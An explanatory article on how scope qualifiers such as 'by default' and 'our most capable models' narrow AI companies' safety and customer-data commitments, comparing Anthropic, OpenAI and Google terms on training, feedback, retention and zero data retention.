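# Scope qualifiers and hedged wording in AI companies' voluntary safety and data commitments

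## What do AI companies promise, and how does wording narrow a promise?

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, make public promises about safety and data. Some promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop training if the tests go badly. Promises about data cover matters such as how long a company keeps a customer's conversations and whether it trains new models on them. Many of these promises are voluntary. A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

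AI companies usually limit their commitments with scope qualifiers, phrases such as "by default" and "our most capable models" that restrict the cases to which a commitment applies. Qualifiers have legitimate uses. A company that ships a small correction to an old model has little reason to repeat months of testing, and a company that promises never to keep any data may have to break that promise if a court orders it to keep some. But several qualifiers can combine to narrow a commitment, and a reader who overlooks them can think the company promised much more than it did.

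### Where the promises appear

AI companies make commitments in at least seven kinds of document. The table gives the usual arrangement for each; individual companies differ.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who relies on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help page | Support or product staff | The company, at any time | Users looking up one feature or setting |
| Blog post | Executives, researchers or press staff | The company, by editing it or posting again | Journalists, investors, the public |
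| Privacy policy | The company's lawyers | The company, within privacy law and usually with notice | Users and privacy regulators |
| Consumer terms | The company's lawyers | The company, usually with notice | Individual users |
| Commercial contract | The company's lawyers, sometimes with the customer's | Both parties, unless the contract lets the provider update it alone | The business customer |
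| Safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with the leadership's approval | The company | Regulators, investors, customers, the public |
| Joint pledge | Government officials and several companies | The signatories together, though any one company can stop following it | Governments and the public |

Five of the seven are the company's alone to change. That power is unilateral amendment, and it matters as much as anything in the text itself. (How far a court would hold a company to each document varies a good deal.)

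A user can also read a promise in one document and miss an exception to it in another. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six US chatbot developers and found that all of them govern their use of chat data through a main privacy policy and other related documents.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Twelve companies published one after a government summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. The reviewers'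 findings about wording do not depend on that benchmark.

The best-known early joint pledge dates from July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The parts of a promise

In *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals*, Bhatia and Breaux (2018) developed a method for breaking down such statements. They annotated 202 statements from the privacy policies of five American retailers. The statements described 281 actions (collecting, keeping, using or passing on data), and for each action they marked the phrases that give details such as who does it, to what data, when, why and with what exceptions. They found 878 such phrases, of 17 types. All but one of the actions had an object, but other details were often missing. Only 13 of the 19 descriptions of keeping data included who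 keeps it, and the whole set had 102 conditions but only 4 exceptions.

An AI company's promise can be divided into much the same parts. If the promise is meant to hold for years, it also matters who judges whether the company kept it and who may change it.

The scope of a promise depends first on who it covers. "We" may mean a whole corporate group or only one company in it, and it may leave out a cloud provider that offers the same model to its own customers. Some sentences name no actor. The retailer Lowe's, for example, told shoppers that "this information may be used" for market research, among other purposes, without specifying in that sentence who would use it.

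How firmly a promise binds a company depends mostly on the verb. A company that says it "will" act has committed to the action, one that "aims to" act has committed only to trying, and one that "may" act has committed to nothing. Wording like "may", which leaves the company to decide whether to act, is called discretionary language, and it is common. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as serious as pausing development. Such wording appeared earlier in privacy policies. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) found words such as "may", "might" and "possibly" in close to 45% of the data flows that Facebook described, and the share of vague flows was no lower after Facebook updated its policy. Companies can also weaken a promise by stating an attitude instead of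 an action. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) gives the example of a company "committed to adopting state-of-the-art security" whose listed practices fall short of that description.

The object of a promise can narrow it even when the verb stays the same. A promise to prevent "severe" harm commits a company to little unless it is clear which harms count as severe. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and the thresholds often relied on "severe" or "acceptable" without defining the word in measurable terms.

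A conditional trigger also narrows a promise, by setting a condition that must hold before the promised action is due. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a trigger in Anthropic's earlier safety framework as binary. Once a model crossed a set threshold, training had to stop unless the company was sure that the model would be safe. That promise did not require a pause below the threshold.

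A carve-out removes cases from a promise that would otherwise cover them, and it is often hard to tell how much it removes. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting the Fog*, read the privacy policies of 95 of the most popular websites in the United States. Of the 83 distinct policies with instructions for deleting personal data, 35 contained a warning that the business might keep some data anyway. Only 12 of those 35 had any description of the kinds of data that might be kept, and only 4 had a complete list. Without a complete list, a user who asks for deletion cannot tell how much of their data the business has agreed to delete.

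If a promise doesn't say who judges whether it has been kept, the company judges itself. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most frameworks who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Even fuller systems depend heavily on the company's own work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic now promises to publish but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

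The right to amend applies to all the other parts of a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, six weeks after version 3.3 took effect. Outsiders can see the changes because Anthropic publishes new versions with a redline, a marked-up copy, but they have no say in them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted the pause promise Semafor describes, which ended the promise without breaking it.

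### Vague, ambiguous, or clear and narrow

People tend to call any unsatisfying promise "vague". Three different faults hide behind that complaint, and they need different repairs.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives "tall" and "disability" as examples. "Disability" raises the question of how much vision loss counts as legal blindness. "Major release" is also vague: everyone would agree that a new flagship model is one and a corrected typo isn't, but they would argue over the updates in between unless the company set a threshold.

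An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. The stock example comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which a man "in the grip of a vice" either has a bad habit or has caught part of his body in a tool. Similarly, "release" can mean a public launch, or it can include the day a company first lets its own staff use a model for real work. The company has to pick one of these meanings, because setting a threshold doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

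A promise can also be clear but cover very little. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point to two cases in the 2023 White House pledge. The companies promised technical means of identifying AI-generated content, but the detailed text covered audio and visual content and left out writing. The pledge also defined the frontier models it targeted as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". "Overall more powerful" is somewhat vague, but the definition clearly excluded a model that only matched the best of the day. Closing gaps like these would take a broader promise, because the text is already clear about what it leaves out.

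Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to measure the first two faults, which they group together as "ambiguity". They give a set of readers a rule and a set of concrete cases, and ask of each case whether the rule permits it and, separately, whether the rule prohibits it. A reader's judgment *x* is the average of the "permits" answer and the reverse of the "prohibits" answer, so it is 1 for a clear yes, 0 for a clear no and 0.5 for a reader who cannot say either. With *m* as the mean of *x* over all readers, the disagreement on that case is

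4 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

and the rule's score is the average over all cases. If 30 readers agree, the disagreement is 0. If 27 say yes and 3 say no, *m* is 0.9 and the disagreement is 0.36. If they split 15 to 15 it is 1, and it is also 1 if all 30 are at a loss. A score means something only in comparison with other rules that the same kind of readers applied to the same cases.

In their test with people, 30 American adults, evenly split by party, judged each of 20 invented university speech policies against 20 cases based on real campus disputes. The researchers also had language models play the readers, and the resulting scores correlated moderately with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.48). Asking a language model directly to rate how ambiguous a policy is worked much worse. The models ranked one set of policies, which the researchers had designed to mislead such ratings, in nearly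 the reverse of the right order, apparently because they responded to how decisive the text sounded. A company's promise may likewise sound firm and still be ambiguous.

The score does not measure how much a promise covers. A clear promise can leave most cases out, and the disagreement on each omitted case depends on how readers interpret the silence. If every reader treats it as permission, the disagreement is 0. If every reader answers that the promise neither permits nor prohibits the case, *x* is 0.5 for all of them and the disagreement is 1.

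Dong and colleagues note that loose wording also lets a rule adapt to technology its drafters did not foresee, and that it may let people who agree on a goal put off the details. The companies that signed the 2023 pledge seem to have put off the details when they agreed to release model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) "only when intended". At the time, Meta published some of its most advanced models openly, and most of the other companies were reluctant to. But the evidence that ambiguity wins wider support is weak. In four large online consultations, Dong and colleagues found no consistent tendency for more ambiguous proposals to appeal to both opposing camps. A separate experiment on group statements found that when the wording was more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly, more agreed mildly, and there was little change among opponents. The participants were members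 of the public, and executives negotiating a pledge with a government may behave differently.

### Coverage: an invented example

To see how the parts combine, take a promise that no company made, written for illustration:

> By default, we will test our most capable models before major releases.

The commitment sounds like a general policy of testing. Suppose that the company makes 20 releases in a year. Eight involve models it counts among its "most capable", which is the model class, or defined group of models, that the commitment covers. Five of those eight releases are "major". For one of the five, the company agrees with a large customer to deliver early and skip the test. The words "by default" allow this, because a default applies only if nobody changes a setting or agrees otherwise.

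| Filter | Releases remaining | Share that passes the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All releases in the year | 20 | |
| "our most capable models" | 8 | 40% |
| "major releases" | 5 | 62.5% |
| "by default", less one exemption | 4 | 80% |

The promise requires a test for 4 releases out of 20. Its coverage, the share of relevant cases in which a commitment requires the promised action, is 20%. Multiplying the shares that the three filters let through gives the same figure: 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.2. Together the filters exclude 16 of the 20 releases, although none looks drastic alone and two of the three let most releases through.

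Vague words such as "major" turn the single figure into a range. Suppose the three releases that the company did not call major were borderline. A stricter reader would count all eight as major and, after the one exemption, conclude that the promise requires tests for 7 of 20, or 35%. Suppose instead that two of the four tested releases were borderline, and the company decided next year to treat similar releases as minor. Coverage would fall to 2 of 20, or 10%, without any change to the promise's wording.

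The figure depends on which cases count as relevant. The company might object that small models pose no serious danger and that only the eight releases in the class should count, which would give 50%. That argument can be fair, but whoever makes it has to do so openly, because the choice more than doubles the figure. Coverage also measures only what the promise requires. The company may test all 20 models, but it could stop testing 16 of them at any time without breaking its promise.

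A promise's coverage also doesn't determine the quality of the testing. The invented sentence doesn't describe the test, set a passing mark or specify who judges the results, so an hour of automated questions the night before launch would satisfy it. It also doesn't commit the company to act on the results.

### Why readers infer more than the text contains

A promise to test a model before release may not say that a bad result would affect the release, though most readers would assume that it would. Ee and O'Brien noticed this gap in the White House pledge. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, but the commitments do not explicitly say that the findings would inform the decision to release.

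Grice called this kind of meaning implicature, which is what a speaker conveys by saying something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan will understand that she is not going, although she has not said so. Grice explained that people treat conversation as a joint effort and expect each other to follow certain maxims: to give as much information as the purpose requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Alan assumes that Barb's reply is relevant, and it is relevant only if work will keep her from the party.

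A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. Barb could add that she might leave work early, and the invented company could add that test results will not by themselves decide whether it releases a model. If that addition does not contradict the promise, the company never promised otherwise. A speaker can also use an implicature to mislead without lying. If Barb does have to work but knows that she is going to the party, she has misled Alan with a true statement. Grice remarked that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead, and a company can do so with a promise that is literally true.

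Critics of Grice's theory object that people do not always cooperate in conversation when their interests diverge, and a company drafting a policy has its own interests. As Chen and colleagues point out, a business gains nothing from being specific, because specific wording restricts what it can do with data later, and leaving a practice out of a policy does not legally prohibit it. A wary reader would therefore not assume that the policy includes everything relevant.

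The other objection is that the reasoning supports too many conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument that leads from "some athletes smoke" to "not all athletes smoke" would work equally well for conclusions that nobody draws, such as that it is false that several athletes smoke. The invented promise has the same problem, because readers can apply Grice's maxims and reach opposite conclusions. One reader may infer that a company careful enough to test its best models surely tests the rest, while another infers that the rest go untested, because a company that tested all its models would have said so. The theory shows how over-reading can happen, but experiments are needed to find out which inference readers tend to make.

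Some of the evidence concerns general statements with no qualifier. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* reviews work on sentences like "ducks lay eggs", which adults in one experiment accepted 85% of the time, although only about half of ducks can lay eggs. The acceptance rate for "sharks attack people" was 77%, although hardly any sharks do. "We test our models" has the same grammatical form, so readers may well accept it as true of a company that tests half of them. *Generics in science communication* found that people take unqualified claims to apply more widely than claims in the past tense or with a "might". Readers can therefore accept an unqualified claim that is true of only a few cases and still take it to apply widely.

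The experiments closest to AI companies' promises are about privacy policies. Chen and colleagues showed 364 Californians extracts from one of nine real policies, with the company's name removed, and asked what the company could do with their data. Three experts in privacy law and practice on the research team had agreed on the right answers. One question was whether the company could still give a person's name and address to an advertiser, for no revenue, after that person had opted out of the "sale" of personal information. The experts' answer was that it probably could. Only 39% of people gave that answer when the policy treated some of the company's sharing as a possible "sale", and only 31% when it treated the company's advertising as one. The explanations people gave for their wrong answers showed that many had assumed an opt-out from sale also covers free transfers, or even all sharing.

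In 47 of the 86 distinct policies that the team read, the business stated that it did not sell personal information. In 34 of those 47, the business also described sharing data with advertisers or for advertising. The denial may be correct under the legal definition of "sale", but a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that the business does not share the data.

Readers also sometimes underestimate their protection. In the same survey, only 35% realised that a business must probably pass a deletion request on to marketing firms that work for it. Tang, Shoemaker and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Privacy*, asked 800 Americans to choose or write definitions of technical terms from privacy policies. For each of the 20 terms that the researchers expected to cause trouble, fewer than 60% of those asked got it right, and for nine of them fewer than 30% did. Some errors made a policy look worse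 than it was. For example, 21% thought that a company could read messages under end-to-end encryption, which exists to prevent that. Many people also misunderstand the term "privacy policy" itself. Tang and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 75% of American consumers believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their data with others, and their own study found the belief still prevalent.

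Both teams recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the percentages may not carry over exactly to the general population. But 74% of Chen's sample had a college degree, compared with 35% of Californians, so it is hard to blame the mistakes on poor education.

Vague wording on its own seems to make people wary. Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, drew up a taxonomy of vague terms from 15 privacy policies and asked people to compare phrases in pairs. They ranked the terms using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each phrase a strength *w* and sets the chance that people pick phrase A over phrase B at *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B)). A phrase with three times the strength of another would be picked in three comparisons out of four. They then ran factorial vignette surveys, in which respondents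 rate short scenarios while the researchers vary the details. The vaguer the wording, the less willing people were to share their information.

In similar surveys, Bhatia and Breaux found the opposite effect for qualifiers that seem informative. People saw less risk in a data practice when the statement included a condition or a purpose. This is reasonable for the sentences they studied, because if a shop collects data only when a customer places an order, the condition restricts the shop. In a safety promise, a condition instead restricts the commitment. A company that says "we will pause if the model crosses the threshold" has not promised to pause in any other case. The surveys didn't test safety promises, so it is a guess that conditions reassure people there too. If they do, a condition would make a promise more reassuring while reducing what the company has to do.

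## What does "by default" leave open in promises about customer data?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise business customers that, by default, they will not train models on the customers' data. Training means adjusting a model's weights using examples, and a business may worry that a model trained on its documents will reveal information from them to a competitor. "By default" describes only the starting position, leaving open who can change it and what counts as a decision to change it. A promise about training also doesn't by itself restrict other uses of the data.

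For individual users the default is the opposite, and both companies may train on their chats unless they opt out. Paying for a subscription does not change this, since Anthropic applies the same terms to the free version of its chatbot Claude and to the paid Pro and Max plans.

### The terms side by side

For individuals, the main texts are Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8; OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1; and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated May 18. For businesses, they are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the OpenAI Services Agreement. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and Anthropic's commercial terms date from June 17, 2025.

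| Product tier | Default | Who can change it | Carve-outs | Retention period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Anthropic may train | The user, in settings | Feedback and safety-flagged chats, even after an opt-out | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off; 5 years for feedback |
| Claude for Work, Anthropic API | No training | The customer, by joining a partner programme | Feedback | Destruction on request, except legal holds and backups; up to 5 years for feedback |
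| ChatGPT for individuals | OpenAI may train | The user, in settings | Feedback; de-identified data | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, or longer for legal, safety or security reasons |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | No training | The customer, by explicit agreement | Feedback | Until the user deletes the chat; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| OpenAI API | No training | The customer, through its data controls | Feedback | 30 days, or longer to meet legal duties or prevent harm |

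An API lets a customer's own software send text to a model. The retention limits for ChatGPT's business plans come from OpenAI's guidance for administrators, and the API figure comes from a summary by ConductAtlas.

Google also treated consumers and organisations differently in the terms it published in 2025. Unless adult users changed their settings, Google saved their chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months and could use them to improve its models. Once human reviewers had read a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Google promised customers of Workspace, its office software for organisations, that it would not train models on their data without permission.

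### Help pages and contracts

In its help article *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic promises business customers that "by default" it will not train on their inputs or outputs. It makes exceptions when customers report feedback or a bug, or otherwise choose to allow the use.

Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* omits "by default" from its promise. It says Anthropic will not use "your chats or coding sessions" to train its models, unless the customer joins the Development Partner Program, under which customers share data with Anthropic. The next paragraph adds exceptions for feedback and any other explicit opt-in, so the exceptions are much the same as in the "by default" version, even though this one sounds firmer because it seems to name the only exception. The promise may also cover less data. "Inputs or outputs" plainly includes text that a customer's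 app sends through the API, while "chats or coding sessions" might not, although the heading above the sentence lists the API.

The contract is the strongest of the three. It states that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services," and in a contract "may not" is a prohibition. Customer Content includes everything the customer and its users submit, and every response. The contract also makes this content confidential, so Anthropic can use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the terms. A customer who believes Anthropic has broken the rule can take the company to arbitration.

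Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also apply, and they prevail over the Commercial Terms where the two conflict. Under the partner programme in those terms, a customer who opts in lets Anthropic use its data "in connection with Anthropic's products and services", of which training is one example. Anthropic can amend the Commercial Terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, and it can edit a help article without notice.

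OpenAI's contract is also firmer than its web pages. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI (2026) promises not to train on business data "by default". In the May 2025 edition of the Services Agreement, it promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees, and ConductAtlas found the same clause in a later edition. The contract therefore covers more than training and specifies how the default can change.

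It is less clear how explicit that agreement has to be. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on March 13, treats feedback in the Playground, a web page where developers try out models, as one way to opt in. A developer who rates an answer there may not realise that the rating counts as consent on behalf of the organisation.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier contract, made the same promise without an exception. The added "unless" weakens the text, but it may only reflect an option that OpenAI already gave customers. OpenAI explains in a help article that organisations can choose to share API data, which it uses to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and inform future training.

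### How data leaves the default

Feedback is probably the exception that people trigger most easily by accident. If an employee on a Claude Team plan pastes a draft contract into a chat, gets a poor summary and clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, including the draft, for up to five years. Anthropic may use the conversation for research and training after separating it from the user's and customer's IDs. The feedback excludes raw files that Claude fetched through a connector, such as one to Google Drive, but it can include text copied into the chat.

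The plan's owner can prevent this by turning off the rating buttons for the whole organisation. Until then, the no-training promise to the employer depends on whether employees use those buttons.

Anthropic's contract does not clearly allow this use. The Commercial Terms let Anthropic use "feedback regarding the Services", but the pasted draft is also Customer Content, on which Anthropic is not allowed to train. The Consumer Terms address this problem by making the related conversation part of the feedback. The Commercial Terms have no such sentence, so a business could argue that its feedback was only the thumbs-down. Anthropic evidently reads the feedback clause more broadly.

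For individual users, giving feedback overrides an opt-out from training. If a Claude user turns training off and then rates an answer, Anthropic can train on that conversation. OpenAI's terms for both individuals and businesses let the company use feedback without restriction, but it is unclear from the feedback clause whether this includes the surrounding chat.

Users can decide whether to give feedback, but not whether Anthropic flags a chat for safety review. Under the Consumer Terms, the company will train on flagged chats even after a user opts out. The stated purposes are to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance its safety research. A good argument for this exception is that a system that detects misuse has to learn from examples of it, and people who plan to misuse a model have the most reason to opt out. But neither the terms nor the privacy policy includes the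 share of chats that Anthropic flags, so a user can't estimate how much the opt-out covers.

This exception has also grown. Under an archived privacy policy, Anthropic could use flagged chats to better enforce its usage rules, including by training models "for use by our Trust and Safety team". The current wording doesn't limit training to those models, and it adds safety research as a purpose.

OpenAI promises users who opt out that it will not train its models on their new conversations, and that sentence has no exception for safety. But the Terms of Use let OpenAI use content to enforce its policies and keep its services safe. Whether OpenAI may train a misuse detector on these conversations depends on what "our models" means in the promise. OpenAI also keeps temporary chats out of training "while they remain temporary".

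A promise about customer data can also depend on whether the customer pays. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited training on content only if it came "from paid Services", so the ban did not cover a business trying out a service for free. The current terms omit the word "paid". Google's 2025 terms for developers who use Gemini through its API also distinguished between free and paid use. Google could use prompts and responses from the free tier to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them, but it promised not to use those of paying customers for that purpose.

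A company's business contract may not cover everything an employee does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, exclude OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, from the business terms, even if the employee signs in with a workspace account. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code, its programming tool, when someone uses it from a Pro or Max account. The default for individual users therefore applies when an engineer works on an employer's code from a personal account.

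### The 2025 order to preserve deleted chats

Companies usually make an exception to their deletion promises when the law requires them to keep data. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them longer for reasons such as a legal requirement. In 2025, this exception affected a large part of ChatGPT's users at once.

The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs of chats that users had asked it to delete. The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also affected API customers, except those with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the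 provider does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place in June. OpenAI warned in a help-centre copy of *How your data is used to improve model performance* that "recent legal developments" might affect retention for certain services.

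The parties agreed to end the order, and Judge Wang approved their agreement on October 9, 2025. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended as of September 26, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

For about four and a half months, OpenAI kept chats that ChatGPT users had deleted. This did not break the company's promise, because the exception for legal duties applied. The order covered only preservation, so it did not change whether OpenAI could train on the chats.

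Anthropic's business contract now has the same kind of exception. In 2024, Anthropic agreed to destroy a customer's confidential information on request, except for copies in automated backups. The current terms also exempt information that Anthropic retains to comply with the law.

### Anthropic reverses its consumer default

Anthropic once made the no-training promise to individuals as well. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024) described Anthropic's approach as "opt-in" and reported that the company would not train on consumer or business data by default.

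Anthropic announced the change on August 28, 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which described it as giving users a "choice" about whether their data would help improve Anthropic's models and strengthen its protections against misuse. It also stressed that users were always in control of the setting. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their chats for five years, about sixty times as long as the existing 30-day period that would still apply if they did not.

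Wheeler (2025) described the same event as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a memo for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online services' terms. Anthropic had previously trained on a user's chats only if the user had enabled the setting, but under the new policy it could do so unless the user disabled it. Wheeler also noted exceptions for feedback and flagged chats, which the main text of Anthropic's announcement does not list as exceptions to the opt-out.

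Both descriptions have some basis, but Wheeler's is more accurate. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after the deadline they had to make a selection to keep using Claude, so Anthropic did not start training on the chats of people who had never seen a notice. But the pop-up's design favoured agreeing to training. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller training switch that was already on. A user who pressed the button without changing the switch agreed to training.

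Anthropic's texts also differ on what happens when a user makes no choice. According to *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), a log of changes, the company may train on chats "if you choose to allow us to". Under the Consumer Terms, it may do so "unless you opt out". If a user does nothing, the log suggests that Anthropic will not train on their chats, but the terms allow it to.

The change applied only to new or resumed chats, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. The word "resumed" is easy to overlook, but a user who reopened an old chat to ask one more question brought that whole chat under the new rules. Anthropic also moved the deadline from September 28 to October 8. A user who relied on Wheeler or the law firm Goldfarb would have had the wrong date, because Wheeler gave the effective date as September 25 and Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s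 Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave August 28.

Anthropic's 2024 promise, as Axios reported it, was about the default. Anthropic could reverse that default for future chats without contradicting the promise, so a user who read "by default" as a lasting policy would have been mistaken.

### What counts as training

In July 2026, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, the chief executives of Microsoft and the software company Palantir, warned businesses against relying on models from the frontier AI companies. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that both saw a risk of losing intellectual property. Nadella argued that customers "pay for intelligence twice", once with money and again with the proprietary knowledge they must reveal to make the model useful. A month earlier, Anthropic had begun requiring 30-day retention of all chats with its most powerful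 models.

Both men had a commercial interest in the warning. Microsoft sells businesses its own AI products and a cloud service for running models from many developers. Palantir sells software that connects a client's data to whichever model the client picks. Microsoft's interest is mixed, because it also held about 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. These interests are a reason to check the warning against the contracts, though they don't make it wrong.

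OpenAI and Anthropic have replied that they do not train their models on enterprise data. That does not fully answer Nadella, who was talking about what customers reveal. Forlini reports that many data security experts think AI companies may have subtler ways to learn how their customers operate. A promise not to "train" on customer data does not rule that out.

Suppose thousands of law firms use Claude to compare contracts, and Anthropic's staff study those chats and decide to build a contract-comparison product. A promise not to train models on customer data would permit this, because no model was trained. Anthropic's confidentiality clause probably would not, because designing a new product neither exercises a right nor fulfills an obligation under the terms. The clause less clearly covers counts of how often customers use a feature, since those need not contain any customer content. OpenAI's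 contract addresses the example more directly by prohibiting the use of content to "develop or improve the Services". On this point, both contracts protect customers better than the companies' short public reply suggests.

Safety classifiers are another borderline case. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless, so a ban on training "models" should include it. The companies' help pages use the phrase "our models", which could more easily mean only Claude or the models behind ChatGPT. Axios drew that distinction when it reported that Anthropic could use flagged chats to improve its abuse detection "though not the models themselves". However, Anthropic said in an old version of its *Privacy Policy* that it used flagged content to train both classifiers and "internal generative models", which produce text as Claude does.

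OpenAI's contract is harder to interpret here. It allows the company to use customer content as necessary to "prevent abuse", a purpose the earlier Business Terms did not list, but the next sentence prohibits using content to improve the services. Using customer content to build a better abuse detector arguably falls under both clauses.

Individuals have less protection against uses other than training. OpenAI may aggregate personal data or remove identifying details, then use the result to study how people use its services and to add features. The paragraph that permits this offers no opt-out. If a user allowed training and later deletes a chat, that does not delete any copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account.

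Anthropic narrowed its wording for individuals in 2026. ConductAtlas placed the January and July versions of its privacy policy side by side. In January, the company could use chats "to train our models and improve our Services, unless you opt out". In July, the corresponding phrase became "to train and improve Anthropic AI models". A user who opted out under the January wording could expect Anthropic to stop using the chats to improve its services as well. The July opt-out mentions only AI models, while improving the services remains on the policy's list of permitted purposes. (The Consumer Terms had already described the setting as an opt-out "of training", so Anthropic may have meant the narrower version all along.)

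The July policy also added research on the societal impacts of AI to the list and allows Anthropic to publish aggregated or anonymised findings about how people use its services. In its summary of the changes, Anthropic did not mention the new opt-out wording and told users that its commitments had not changed. ConductAtlas rated the July revision low severity and recorded another change to the policy on September 12.

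OpenAI makes a broader promise in an agreement for US government buyers. It promises not to use their content to develop or improve its services, "to train any models" or "otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit agreement. The exception is fine-tuning and similar work done solely for that customer. The ban on training any models would cover an experimental model that OpenAI never sells, which a promise about improving "the Services" might miss. The ban on using content for "commercial advantage" would cover studying customers' chats to plan a new product, even if no one trains a model on them.

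## How did a new class of models change the promise to keep no customer data?

A provider can store a customer's prompts for years without training on them, so some businesses want a separate promise that it will not store them at all. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this promise, called zero data retention (ZDR), to customers they approve. When Anthropic released a new class of models in June 2026, it excluded them from ZDR and required 30 days of storage. By December, eligible customers could again use those models under an arrangement called ZDR, but in this version the customer stores the data.

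### Zero data retention before June 2026

In a help article that predates the new rule, Anthropic said that "some" enterprise API customers "may" have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, subject to its approval. Anthropic would keep these customers' prompts and responses only to meet legal duties or fight misuse. It also kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could still have a record that a prompt looked dangerous after deleting the prompt.

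Under the misuse exception, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat, according to *API and data retention*, part of the company's technical documentation. ZDR also doesn't cover some features of the API. Anthropic keeps batches (sets of requests submitted together for later processing) for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. The API usually doesn't block these features for ZDR customers, so a developer could upload a confidential file, get a normal response and never learn that the promise didn't apply to it.

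The promise also covers only the organisation for which Anthropic has enabled it. A customer that creates a second organisation under the same account has to ask again. The Claude chat app on Team and Enterprise plans does not qualify. Claude Code can qualify on an Enterprise plan, but Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that customers cannot enable it themselves.

OpenAI's version also has an exception, stated only in a footnote to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

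### The rule of June 9, 2026

Anthropic gave some warning of the change. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it said it had finished an internal study in March on how different retention practices could improve its safeguards. On May 5 it decided not to set another public goal on the subject, but disclosed that it was working on retention for "certain future models".

The rule took effect five weeks later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied it to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and to Claude Fable 5, which was generally available. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against biological misuse and cyberattacks. The rule also applies to future models "with similar capabilities" that Anthropic designates as covered models. Earlier models kept their existing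 terms.

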